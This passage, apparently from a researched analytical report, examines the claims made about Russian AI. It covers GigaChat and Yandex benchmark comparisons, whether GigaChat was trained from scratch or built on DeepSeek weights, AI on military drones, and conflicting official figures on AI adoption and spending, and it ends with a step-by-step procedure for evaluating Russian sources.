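Sber's own scores do not support any single figure. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer's command line, GigaChat 4 scored 71.26 per cent and DeepSeek 4.1 scored 61.80. On HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 23.91 per cent and DeepSeek 43.42. Two other open-weight models, the Chinese GLM-5.3 and the French Mistral 4 Large, beat GigaChat 4 on Terminal-Bench, though GLM-5.3 led by less than half a point. Antipov notes that GigaChat's developers ran all these comparisons by their own method and that the results need independent checking.

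Even the improvement over the previous model depends on which scores are used for that model. The GigaChat 4 release lists GigaChat 3.5 Ultra at 30.30 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 64.70 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the model card from Sber's July release, gave 13.48 and 42.6. The higher figures probably belong to the reasoning version Sber added in September, since the July model answered without a long reasoning stage. A change in the testing software could also explain part of the difference.

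Sber's claims also depend on which rivals it chooses. ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4* (2026), a news agency's summary of the press release, reports that the model joined the group of leaders in a comparison with the world's top open models. That comparison leaves out the closed American models, which are the strongest. In March 2025, according to www1.ru's *Sber Launches GigaChat 2.0* (2025), the bank advertised a win over GPT-4o, which was then ten months old. Journalists also choose older models for comparison. Dexter's *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini* (2026) presented the September reasoning model as the Russian answer to two foreign models from the first half of 2025.

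In May 2026 Yandex chose an easier comparison, saying that Alice AI LLM Flash did better than GPT-5.4 mini in 56 per cent of business tasks. A "mini" model is a developer's cheap version, and 56 per cent is not far above an even split. The figure for dialogue was 73 per cent, so the model must have done less well on the other tasks. *Yandex challenges GPT* (www1.ru, 2026) claims in its headline that the model is five times cheaper than Western counterparts, but the article says it is almost five times cheaper than "previous solutions", which may well mean Yandex's own.

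#### Results from outside the companies

Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) describes an exam that the Moscow institute set for GigaChat in March. Its professors wrote 500 new multiple-choice questions on nine areas of computer science, and GigaChat answered 76.9 per cent correctly. (384 correct answers would be 76.8 per cent and 385 would be 77, so the figure may be an average over the nine areas.) A commission gave it a 4, or "good", on the Russian five-point scale. Using new questions strengthens the test, because a model can't have memorised the answers. But the institute compared GigaChat with a master's graduate, not with DeepSeek or other foreign models, so the exam doesn't measure the gap between them.

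A better guide to how far a model is from the front of the field is the index kept by Epoch AI, an American research group, which combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, a page about one Chinese model, gives the best score of any model as 173. Three Chinese models released in February 2026, two from Alibaba and one from Z.ai, have 147 or 148. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Qwen 3.5 Plus was 13th of 158 models at its release and later fell to 83rd of 242.

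Sber's July figures put GigaChat 3.5 Ultra just behind DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. As a rough estimate, that would place it near or below the Chinese models of February, and so about 25 points or more behind the leader. GigaChat 4 is clearly stronger, but Sber's test results can't be converted to Epoch's scale. A model a month behind DeepSeek would also be further behind the American models.

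### Who runs MERA

Sber often cites MERA, a set of Russian-language tests with a public ranking. In March 2025, the company claimed a leading place there for GigaChat 2 Max. *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)* claims first place for the next flagship, with a score of 0.683.

The organisers of MERA compete on their own benchmark. Researchers from Sber and several Russian universities created it with the backing of the AI Alliance, which Vedyakhin chairs. Alena Fenogenova, Artem Chervyakov and Nikita Savushkin co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced it. All three are also GigaChat developers and co-wrote the paper on that model, *GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues).

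This doesn't mean anyone cheated. Russia needs tests in Russian, and few organisations there have the staff to write them. But people who helped design the questions know which kinds of skill earn points, even if the answers are secret. The scores on Sber's July model card show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
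| MERA (tasks in Russian) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

Both GigaChat models beat DeepSeek comfortably on MERA but lose to it on the other three tests in the table. GigaChat 3.5 is much better than 3.1 on average but worse on MERA, so a buyer who looked only at MERA would have picked the weaker model. GigaChat may be better at Russian than DeepSeek, which is useful to Russian users. Sber deserves some credit for publishing a table in which its new model scores lower than the old one on Sber's favourite test and narrowly loses to DeepSeek on average.

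### What "independent" can mean

A company that calls its model independent may have done one of three things, each of which leaves different traces. It may have designed and trained everything itself. It may have taken a published architecture (the plan of how the network's layers fit together) and trained its own weights from random starting values. Or it may have downloaded a foreign model's weights and continued training them.

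| Evidence | Own architecture and weights | Published architecture, own weights | Foreign weights, further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | New design and a full training run | Credit to the original designers, then a full training run | The name of a starting model, or too little training for the model's ability |
| Configuration files | Own names and dimensions | Foreign names, often with different dimensions | Names and dimensions that match the foreign model |
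| Tokenizer | Own vocabulary | Usually own vocabulary | Usually the foreign vocabulary, perhaps with Russian additions |
| Weights | Unrelated to other models | Unrelated to other models | Close resemblance in layer after layer |

The configuration files are short texts that list settings such as the number of layers and their width. They are the easiest evidence to check but also the easiest to edit. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. A model learns what each number stands for, so a developer who continues from foreign weights has a good reason to keep the old numbering. Someone training from scratch can also borrow a tokenizer, though, so a match suggests foreign weights but doesn't prove their use.

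Similar weights are much harder to explain away. A tester can take the same block of weights from two models, write each as a list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculate their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 for identical lists and nearly 0 for unrelated ones. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 17 million numbers. Chance alone would typically produce a similarity of only about 0.0002 for a block that size, so a value of 0.5 would be overwhelming evidence of a common origin.

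A low value is less conclusive. A developer can shuffle the order of a network's internal units without changing its answers, which defeats a simple comparison until the tester matches up the units. Very long further training also weakens the resemblance. None of these methods detects whether a developer trained new weights on text written by a foreign model, which would still be a kind of dependence.

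#### GigaChat: DeepSeek's design, Sber's training

Sber has said for some time that it trains GigaChat from scratch. Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025) repeated the claim about two models the bank released that November. The description of one of them, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, calls the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3" and lists three borrowed techniques, but says that Sber trained it from scratch on its own data.

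The files of an earlier, smaller model also show reliance on DeepSeek. The file list in Hugging Face's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct* includes configuration_deepseek.py and modelling_deepseek.py, and the model is tagged "deepseek". Sber's instructions for a later model, in Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, refer users to DeepSeek's guide to running DeepSeek models.

When GigaChat's developers released version 3.1, they denied that it was DeepSeek with some Russian training on top, as people had understandably suspected. According to AI-Radar, an Italian site that relayed the announcement, they said they had pretrained both new models from scratch with their own data and computers, and that this was "not a DeepSeek fine-tune".

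The file names do not contradict the denial, because those files contain the code for building the network, which anyone can use to train a new one from scratch. Some evidence also supports the denial. Sber's model card lists 685 billion parameters for the DeepSeek V3.2 base model, whereas GigaChat 3 Ultra has about 702 billion, so Sber can't simply have renamed the Chinese model. Mamedov and colleagues also describe a new tokenizer designed for Russian. Someone copying the model could produce both differences by adding layers and replacing the vocabulary, but that would take a lot of work.

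Sber has made further checks possible by publishing checkpoints, copies saved during training, for both GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4. A network that starts from random values is nearly useless at first and improves quickly, while one that starts from DeepSeek's weights can already write. If the earliest checkpoints go back far enough, the difference will be obvious. Anyone can also compare the finished weights with DeepSeek's, since both are public. Releasing this much would be unwise if Sber's claim of independence were false.

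On this evidence, "trained from scratch" is probably true, but "independent" needs qualifying. GigaChat 3.5 combined one of DeepSeek's techniques with another type of layer in an arrangement of Sber's own design. GigaChat 4 handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out the most relevant earlier passages instead of processing the whole text. Developers everywhere borrow published ideas like these. The hardware is harder to replace. Sber suggests running GigaChat 4 on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 processors each, and US export rules bar the sale of H100s to Russia.

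#### Yandex: starting from open weights

Yandex, by contrast, started Alice AI LLM from open-source model weights and then ran full pretraining, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*. Reports in 2025 linked Yandex's models to Alibaba's Qwen family, but the catalogue does not name the starting model.

Yandex's defenders can point to the second step, full pretraining, which trains the model again on a huge amount of text rather than only adjusting how it responds. A search company has a great deal of Russian text, so the resulting model may know much more about Russia than the original did. But the starting weights already contained grammar, facts and some programming ability from training that somebody else had paid for. How much of Alice AI is Yandex's own work depends on how long the company trained it and on how much data.

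Outsiders can't check Yandex's claim of independence by comparing weights, because Yandex has not released them, but they could compare tokenizers. An online service that charges by the token reveals how many tokens it counts in a text, so a tester could submit odd strings and see whether the counts match Qwen's. A close match over thousands of strings would be strong evidence of a shared vocabulary, but a mismatch would prove little, since Yandex could have changed the vocabulary.

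This makes Vedyakhin's example awkward. He accurately called Yandex's models "proprietary", since Yandex owns and sells them. They are also independent in that Alibaba could not switch off weights Yandex had already downloaded. But they are not evidence that Russia could have made a model of that quality without foreign help. Yandex's customers can use both DeepSeek and the company's own models through Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio*.

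### What the government and the army build on

Russian developers of government and military software often use foreign models more directly. CSIS found in its April 2026 study of Russian drones and AI that these developers adapt open-weight models for both kinds of software. It names Meta's Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

The study makes the broader claim that Russia's national strategy is to build on foreign models instead of developing large ones from scratch. That is too sweeping if Sber's account of GigaChat is right, but it fits the official AI strategy, which names the United States and China as the leaders and, on CSIS's reading, does not present Russia as a competitor in frontier research. The claim fits less well with Vladimir Putin's April 2025 call to put domestically produced, "protected" AI into command systems, because a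 foreign model on a closed Russian network may be protected but is domestic only in that a Russian firm installed it.

Open-weight models appeal to military programmers because they are free, work without an internet connection and send no records to a company like Anthropic, which banned the drone-swarm developers. The Russian army can use any open-weight model in the world, so the quality of GigaChat is a poor measure of the language models available to it.

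### Dubow's argument

In an opinion article for The Moscow Times, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Ben Dubow (2026) argues that Russia lags in frontier models but is becoming "a leader in applying machine learning to acts of war". He blames the lag on foreign policy, saying that the seizure of Crimea in 2014 isolated Russian academics just as modern AI was taking off and that the full-scale invasion of 2022 drove technical workers abroad. He attributes the military progress to heavy investment in narrower uses, and his main example is the Molniya strike on Zaporizhzhia.

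"Leader" is the weakest part of this claim, since the drone in that strike missed its target. Anna Nadibaidze, interviewed for Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), thinks Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI, but she does not consider Russia less of a threat for that reason. Serhii Beskrestnov says Russia is ahead in neural networks on drones, and RT also reported his view that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale. They may both be right, because Nadibaidze is also discussing command software, where Ukraine had a long head start.

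Dubow's explanation is also open to question, because the state does not seem to have invested heavily in the Molniya from the start. According to CSIS, civilian engineers and volunteers developed the drone in what amounted to garages, and the state paid for mass production once the drone had proved effective.

He is more convincing when he treats language models and drones as separate contests, because they need very different amounts of computing power. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per active parameter per token. GigaChat 4 has 41 billion active parameters, and Sber planned to train it on about 20 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a thousand of them would need about 140 days. Experts quoted by Vedomosti before the release estimated the model's development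 cost at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–70 million.

The object detector that Beskrestnov found on Russian drones is tiny by comparison. Its largest standard version needs about 200 billion operations to process a picture and about three times as many to learn from one. Training it on 100,000 pictures, a hundred times each, would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 800,000 times fewer than training GigaChat 4. A single good graphics card could do this in a few days.

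The two differ just as much in the hardware they need to run. Sber's suggested set-up for GigaChat 4 has 1,280 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the detector's parameters fit into less than 0.2 gigabytes. At ten pictures a second the detector needs about two trillion operations a second, which a Jetson Orin can manage on a drone's battery. This difference also affects what sanctions can do. A smuggler can bring in small modules a few at a time, and CSIS attributed 57 per cent of the processors among the AI-related parts recovered from Russian drones to American firms. Training a large language model takes thousands of much more expensive chips working together in one building for months.

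Language models and drone detectors also need different data. GigaChat's developers drew on web pages, computer code, documents and mathematical problems in many languages, and their American and Chinese competitors have at least as much of this material. A drone's detector needs labelled pictures of vehicles and people seen from the air over Ukraine, in snow, smoke and poor light, and few armies have more of these than Russia's.

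A weak language model would matter more if drones needed to understand a scene instead of finding one kind of object in it. An order such as "follow the lorry that left the depot and ignore the ambulances" requires a model that connects pictures with language, which needs far more memory than a detector. But Russian engineers could start with a small open-weight model from China instead of waiting for Sber or Yandex to build one.

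## Official figures on AI spending and use

Companies that build Russia's language models also help measure how widely AI is used. Yandex and the consultancy Yakov and Partners surveyed 150 technical directors of large companies and announced in January 2026 that 71 per cent of such companies used generative AI in at least one business function (AKM's *The share of large Russian companies using generative AI has exceeded 70%* (2026)). In June, Deputy Finance Minister Ivan Chebeskov told a development bank's forum that more than 70 per cent of companies in Russia used AI in their daily work and that the figure would soon reach 100 per cent. RIA Novosti's *Минфин cпрогнозировал переход всех российских компаний на использование ИИ* (2026) ("Finance Ministry predicts that all Russian companies will switch to using AI") gives no source for the 70 per cent figure.

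He may have had the Yandex study in mind. If so, he dropped the word "large", widened generative AI to AI in general, and changed use in one business function to use in daily work.

The state's own statistics are far lower. Rosstat, the statistics agency, surveys large and medium organisations. The Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow, designed the survey method and analyses the answers. Its *Распространение ИИ в организациях разной величины* (2026) ("The spread of AI in organisations of different sizes") found that 4.8 per cent of these organisations used AI in 2024. HSE does this work on a state assignment, so it has no obvious reason to make the government look bad.

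### The same firms, four rates

Honest figures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 organisations, ten have 2,000 employees each and 990 have 50 each. Seven of the large organisations and 41 of the small ones have installed an AI system. In another 352, the only AI is a free chatbot that an employee uses for work.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
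| Organisations with an installed AI system | 48 of 1,000 | 4.8% |
| The same, among the ten large ones only | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Employees whose organisation has installed one | 16,050 of 69,500 | 23% |
| Organisations where anybody uses AI for work | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

In the real figures, size explains only part of the gap. HSE found a rate of 14.9 per cent among organisations with more than 500 staff, which is three times the average but far below 71 per cent. Random error doesn't explain the rest, since it is only about seven points either way in a sample of 150. The two surveys were also done at different times, and chatbots were spreading quickly in 2025. Yandex's "large" companies may be much larger than Rosstat's, and directors who agree to discuss AI trends probably work for companies that use some AI. HSE's definition of AI is not especially narrow, since it includes image, speech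 and text processing as well as decision support. But an organisation that fills in a statistical form may not count a chatbot that its accountant uses privately.

Rosstat's figure leaves out small businesses and includes universities and research institutes, so it isn't a figure for "Russian companies". The label "large and medium" is also misleading, because around three-fifths or more of the organisations must have had 100 staff or fewer. That share follows from the rates, which were 4.1 per cent in this group, at least 6 per cent in every bigger group and 4.8 per cent overall.

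HSE's 2026 report on AI in Russian science gives a second rate from the same year's data, 5.8 per cent, which is the share among organisations that use any digital technology. The two rates are consistent if about 83 per cent of organisations use such technology. CNews' *Использование цифровых технологий организациями в 2025 году (экспресс-информация ИСИЭЗ НИУ ВШЭ)* (2026) reports about 84 per cent for 2025, slightly more than the year before.

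The 5.8 per cent was 0.4 points lower than in 2023. Over the same year the rate in the European Union's business sector rose by 5.5 points to 13.5 per cent, HSE calculated from EU data. For 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that 20 per cent of businesses and more than 52 per cent of large ones used AI, Kommersant reported in November 2026. These surveys cover different kinds of organisation, so the exact gap means little. The fall in Russia's rate while the EU's rose is harder to dismiss, though Rosstat's rate may well have risen since 2024.

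Journalists also introduce errors. The headline of www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence storms Russian business* (2025) gives 45 per cent as the share of companies using AI, but the article gives it as the share of employees. bne IntelliNews' *At least 7% of Russian companies adopt AI for HR tasks* (2026) gives 57 per cent in its first sentence, so the headline is probably missing a digit. Percentages can also mislead when they cover only organisations that use AI. HSE reported in 2025 that 66 per cent of organisations with AI used it to process images and 36 per cent to process text. These groups were about 3 per cent and under 2 per cent of all the organisations surveyed.

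Companies that sell AI tend to report the highest adoption rates. CNews' *Исследование «Инфосистемы Джет»: 86% крупных российских компаний уже используют большие языковые модели* (2026) reports a finding by the IT firm Jet Infosystems that 86 per cent of large Russian companies use language models.

Official figures can also understate AI use. *Economic Impact of AI Implementation Assessed in Russia* (www1.ru, 2024) reports that in May 2024 Dmitry Chernyshenko, about to be reappointed deputy prime minister, told parliament that more than 2,000 companies had adopted AI. Rosstat's survey for that year included over 15,000 organisations that used it. The same article says that about 20 per cent of companies use generative AI. If only about 2,000 companies use any AI, that could be a share of all Russian companies only if the country had about 10,000 companies or fewer, so it may be a share of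 the 2,000.

#### Counting people

Claims about individuals have the same weakness. In September 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Vesti that more than half of Russians used Russian AI models, and that this showed how good the models were. Eleven months earlier, the audience-research firm Mediascope had found that 26 per cent of the population used AI services of any kind in a month and 5 per cent in a day. The title of www1.ru's *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (2025) overstates the monthly figure. Use has surely grown since, and Grigorenko did not specify a period, so his figure could include people who tried a chatbot once.

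His conclusion about quality doesn't follow in any case. Some foreign companies, including Anthropic, block users in Russia. HSE interviewed 30 leading Russian scientists for its report on science, and they generally preferred foreign models, largely because of the domestic models' shortcomings.

The government is now producing more of these statistics itself. Its survey of organisations and public authorities supplies the indicators for the national AI strategy, according to HSE's AI news site. In June 2026 Grigorenko spoke of nearly 200 targets in 13 sectors, and in July he told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that indicators were ready for 19 sectors, with an emphasis on real effects such as higher profits and lower costs. Profit is a better measure than adoption, but an agency that has to meet a target has a strong incentive to call old software AI.

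### Money planned and money spent

Figures for AI "funding" in Russia differ by a factor of several hundred because they refer to different stages of spending.

| Stage | Billion roubles | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Planned from the federal budget | 56.8, later 24.6 | To 2024; to 2030 |
| Expected from non-budget sources, mainly companies | 160, later 14 | Not stated |
| Budgeted by the federal government | 5.2 | 2024 |
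| Spent by companies and public bodies | 176.1 | 2025 |
| Revenue that companies earn with AI | 1,900 (forecast) | 2025 |

*Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI* (Buksha, 2025), an article on the site Russia.Post, compares the 2019 and 2023 plans and presents the drop in funding as a retreat. It gives the years covered by the federal money, which show a larger cut per year than in total. If the first plan covered five years and the second seven, annual federal funding fell from about 11 billion roubles to 3.5 billion.

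The second period is doubtful, though. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in September 2023 that the next year's budget had 5.2 billion for AI, according to a TASS report, *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*. That is more than a fifth of the 24.6 billion that was supposed to last until 2030, and would leave only about 3.2 billion a year for the other six years. The government may have planned to cut annual spending on a declared priority, or the 24.6 billion may cover a shorter period or only one of several programmes.

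Buksha gives no years for the fall in non-budget money from 160 billion to 14 billion. Different periods are unlikely to explain it, because the first plan would have to cover more than eleven times as many years as the second for the annual sums to be equal. A change in which projects the plans included could explain it. The 160 billion was what officials hoped others would contribute, so dropping it from a plan does not mean that companies stopped spending.

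The consultancy FinExpertiza calculated from Rosstat data that companies and public bodies spent 176.1 billion roubles on adopting and using AI in 2025, 95 per cent more than in 2024, CNews reported in October 2026. That is more than officials had once hoped to raise over several years.

The doubling came from finance and insurance, where spending rose by 90.7 billion, or 159.6 per cent, while the total rose by about 86 billion. If the figures are all in the same prices, spending in the rest of the economy fell from roughly 33 billion to 29 billion. Spending grew quickly in some other sectors, including property and transport, so the remaining sectors must have cut theirs quite sharply. Finance now accounts for about five-sixths of the total. Much of that is probably Sber's, though the published figures do not name companies.

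The largest figure, which measures something different from the others, comes from the research firm Smart Ranking. It expected the AI market to reach 1.9 trillion roubles in 2025, with five companies taking 95 per cent of the revenue. It put 2024 AI revenue at 500 billion roubles for Yandex and 400 billion for Sber. In *Российский рынок ИИ в 2025 году может вырасти до 1,9 трлн рублей* (2025), people in the industry told www1.ru that these estimates might be too high, since AI is not these companies' main business. A search engine may use AI to place advertisements, but most of its advertisers would have paid it without the AI.

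### A "substantial portion" of the budget

A 2025 article on Russian military AI in Eurasia Daily Monitor, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, says in its summary that Russia is allocating "a substantial portion of its state budget" to AI-driven military research. The article's only budget figures come from Chernyshenko. In January 2025, according to the article, he announced 5 per cent of the state budget for research in AI and 15 per cent for other research that uses AI tools.

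The 5 per cent can't be a share of the whole federal budget. HSE calculated that all civil science would get 850 billion roubles from the 2025 federal budget, which www1.ru's *Authorities to Allocate 850 Billion Rubles to Science in 2025* (2025) gives as 2.9 per cent of the total. Five per cent of the budget would therefore be nearly 1.5 trillion roubles, far more than the government spends on all civil science. Chernyshenko most likely meant 5 per cent of the money for research. That would be about 42 billion roubles, or about 0.14 per cent of the budget, and not all of it would be military.

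HSE's total leaves out military research. Its *Сколько федеральный бюджет потратит на гражданскую науку в 2025 году?* (2025) ("How much will the federal budget spend on civil science in 2025?") counts only budget lines with a civil purpose, and much defence spending is secret, so outsiders can't rule out large sums for military AI. A defender of the Monitor could point to this gap, but secrecy isn't evidence for the claim, and the public figure the article offered as evidence doesn't support it.

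The drones give a rough idea of scale. Even a million Jetson modules at $500 each would cost about 40 billion roubles, again around a seventh of 1 per cent of the budget. Development, data and training add to that, but nothing found in the wreckage requires a substantial share of state spending. The total also depends on what counts as AI spending. Including the full price of every missile with a neural network on board, rather than just its computer and software, could make the total much larger without any increase in Russia's AI work.

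### Eleven trillion roubles by 2030

The forecast that officials quote most often was originally conditional on maximum investment. In September 2023 Chernyshenko's office said that mass adoption of AI would add 11.2 trillion roubles to GDP in total by 2030, "with maximum investments over 5 years", according to TASS. According to Buksha, the government cut its investment plans that year. In November 2025 President Putin nevertheless described more than 11 trillion roubles as a goal of the national strategy (TASS's *Putin orders creation of national plan for implementation of generative AI* (2025)), which made the forecast a target that ministries were supposed to meet.

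It is also unclear whether the 11 trillion is for one year or a total over several years. "In total by 2030" suggests a running total. But TRT World's *Russian PM* (2024) reports that Mishustin said in February 2024 that an effect of over 10 trillion would add almost 6 per cent to GDP. At the time, 10 trillion was about 6 per cent of one year's GDP, which suggests a single-year figure. Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia* gives a starting point of 0.2 trillion in 2022. If the yearly contribution rose from there in equal steps to produce a running total of 11.2 trillion, it would be only about 2.3 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of what the single-year reading requires.

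Progress reports on the goal are no easier to check. In November 2022, Chernyshenko said he expected "exactly 1 trillion rubles" from AI within a couple of years (Interfax, 2022). Fourteen months later, Mishustin announced that AI's economic effect had reached about 1 trillion. Sberbank then forecast 1.8 trillion for 2025, according to PLUSworld's *AI to add 1.8 trillion rubles to Russia's GDP in 2025* (2025). That is about ten rubles of GDP for every ruble Rosstat's respondents spent on AI that year, although some of the benefit would come from earlier spending.

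The organisations that use AI are much less sure of its effects. In the Rosstat survey for 2024, 20 per cent of them said that it had raised productivity, 30 per cent said that it had not, and half could not say. Since only 4.8 per cent of organisations used AI, about 1 per cent of all organisations reported a gain in productivity. AI could still have a large effect on GDP if a few very big companies accounted for most of it, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that effect to the nearest trillion when half the users don't know whether their own productivity has risen. HSE's own forecasters wrote in 2025 that relatively few enterprises used AI successfully and that mass adoption was likely only by about 2035.

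Chernyshenko has also said that companies using AI contributed more than 22 trillion roubles to GDP in 2021. This may be accurate, but it counts everything those companies produced, so it would include the entire output of an oil company that used a single chatbot. The figure is about a hundred times the 0.2 trillion roubles credited to AI itself the following year.

### Rankings and supercomputers

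Many international comparisons rely on Russian statistics, so they are not an independent check on them. Mishustin called Russia one of the world's three leaders in digital technology. Eurasia Daily Monitor put Russia among the top ten countries for the integration of AI into public life and the economy, but it cited the Russian news site Lenta.ru and named no index. That ranking is hard to believe, at least for business, because Russia's adoption rate is less than half the EU average.

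Published indexes depend on what their compilers can collect. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, gives credit for having a national AI strategy, so Russia gained from publishing one in 2019 whether or not it carried the strategy out. Indexes based on papers and patents don't rely on ministers' promises, but they have the same weaknesses as CSET's paper counts. Broader indexes draw heavily on national statistics. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, cites Russia's poor showing in the Global Talent Competitiveness Index and research spending that has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. He blames weak property rights and courts, and calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that Russia will produce its own OpenAI, but they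 are little help in assessing its drones.

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations. Owners run the standard test program and submit the result. In November 2021, the last list before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia had seven of the 500 machines. The fastest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, ranked 19th. But submission is voluntary. Chinese centres stopped entering their best machines years ago, and a Russian owner with smuggled Nvidia chips has good reason not to disclose them. If a country stops submitting, its listed machines will fall in the ranking as others enter newer ones, even if it is still buying more. The test also uses high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise calculations.

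The list therefore gives only an outdated minimum for Russia's computing power. GigaChat 4 suggests a more recent minimum, the equivalent of about a thousand H100s for several months. Buksha writes that grey-market importers bring H100s into Russia but mostly offer older chips, which keeps the country two or three years behind. No public source gives a reliable total for the chips in Russian companies, let alone military institutes.

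## How to read Russian sources on AI

| Case | Who made the claim | Stage claimed | Evidence that tested it | Time taken | How outsiders erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uran-9 robot | Defence ministry, May 2018 | Tried successfully in the field | Anisimov's conference paper | About six weeks | Mostly believed too much |
| KUB-BLA drone | Journalists, reading the maker's advertising, March 2022 | Used in the field, choosing its own targets | Allen's rereading of the press releases | About ten weeks | Believed too much |
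| Command software | Defence ministry on Svod, August 2025; no official on Glaz/Groza | Svod announced, later issued to units | Bondar's study; no measurements for Svod | Svod still open after 15 months; Glaz/Groza about two years | Too much about Svod, too little about Glaz/Groza |
| V2U and Molniya drones | Ukrainian officials and specialists, 2025–26 | Tried in the field, choosing their own targets | Wreckage | Four months (V2U), seven weeks (Molniya) | Too little at first |
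| Drone-swarm developers | The developers, in private | Prototype software with state funding | Anthropic's account records | Four months; funding still unverified | Too little, since nobody knew of them |
| GigaChat | Sber | Released and trained from scratch | Model files | Still being checked | Too little, since some suspected a renamed DeepSeek |
| Companies' use of AI | Deputy finance minister, June 2026 | At work in over 70 per cent of companies | The state's own survey | None, as the survey covered 2024 | Too much, if they took the figure at face value |

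The times run from the claim, or from the first known use if nobody had announced the system, until the evidence became public.

In five of the seven cases, the best evidence came from Russians or Russian documents: Anisimov's paper, ZALA's own press releases, military journals and Telegram groups, Sber's files, and the state survey. Only the drones and the swarm software required evidence from outside Russia. A reader who distrusts everything in Russian would throw away most of the evidence against the exaggerations.

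Outsiders checked claims quickly when they could obtain something to examine, such as a press release or a circuit board. Checking claims about Svod has been slow because only its users know how well it works, and the users quoted so far were speaking to their minister.

The publicised systems and the less publicised ones also started differently. Officials promoted the Uran-9, Marker and Svod before many soldiers had used them. Glaz/Groza, the Kuryer robot and the Molniya reached soldiers first and received most of their state support later. Soldiers soon drop a cheap tool that doesn't work, but officials could still parade a robot through Red Square after it had failed in Syria.

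But this comparison favors the little-publicized tools, because their failures are nearly impossible to see from outside. If a volunteer's program crashed on its first day at the front, it left no press release or wreckage, and nobody has counted it. This is partly why the table has so few such failures. GigaChat also shows that a heavily advertised product can exist and work. It is more useful to ask whether anyone was using a system before officials praised it than how loudly they praised it.

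### A procedure

Most of these steps take minutes, although the traces in step 6 may take a year to appear.

1. Find the first Russian-language source. English versions can lose exactly the detail a reader needs. In Mind Matters News' *Samuel Bendett on AI Development in Russia*, Bendett gives the Russian name of the Advanced Research Foundation, the body behind Marker, but the transcript has "foreign language" in its place. With the name (Фонд перспективных исследований) anyone can look up the foundation's own announcements.

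2. Fix the exact claim and its stage. In a June 2020 talk, transcribed in CNAS's *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), Bendett relayed a plan for Marker to become a "fully autonomous weapon". He went on to explain that an operator would designate the target and the robot would choose its route and its weapon. That is an announcement about navigation and the choice of weapon, and the target is still a human's choice. "AI" needs the same care. Bendett listed the ministry's areas of AI research as neural networks, heuristic search (a way to find good answers when exact methods are too slow) and knowledge-based systems. A program that only follows rules written by officers could count as a knowledge-based system, so a weapon can "use AI" in the ministry's sense without having learned anything.

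3. Identify the speaker's interest. Bendett told Mind Matters News that the state is probably the biggest investor in Russian high technology and that private firms partly depend on it. A company director or university rector who praises a project in public may be talking to the people who pay for it. The same dependence discourages criticism. Asked in the 2020 talk whether he had seen any civilian resistance in Russia to military AI, Bendett said that he had seen nothing like the pushback at Google. The state pays for practically all such research, he explained, and "you don't bite the hand that feeds you".

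4. Count repeated reports of one statement once. In the CNAS talk Bendett put the Russian drone fleet at over 2,000, with 300 more systems promised each year. Seventeen months later Putin also said "more than 2,000". Deliveries at the promised rate would have added about 425 systems, so either losses were heavy or he was repeating an old number. Targets can also come back as forecasts. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, cite a Chinese analyst who estimated in 2023 that unmanned systems would make up 30 per cent of Russia's forces by 2025. The Russian ministry had set itself a 30 per cent target for that year back in 2014, and the estimate is very probably the target under another name. Similarly, Dubow and several news sites described the strike on Zaporizhzhia, but most of what they knew about the wreckage came from one newspaper's investigation.

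5. Seek a source with a different interest. A second outlet is not enough. Rogozin's admission that the army had lost interest in Marker is worth more than a pile of sceptical articles, because he had promoted the robot himself.

6. Look for later traces. A contract shows that somebody meant to pay, a training course that somebody expects soldiers to use the system, and wreckage that it flew. Complaints are underrated. People rarely complain about software they have never had to use, so a post about a program that keeps crashing is better evidence of use than a general's praise. Sometimes a reader can say in advance what to look for. The ministry wrote standard object labels for the combat-footage service that Militarnyi reported. If those labels turn up in the files of a crashed drone, they will connect the project with a weapon.

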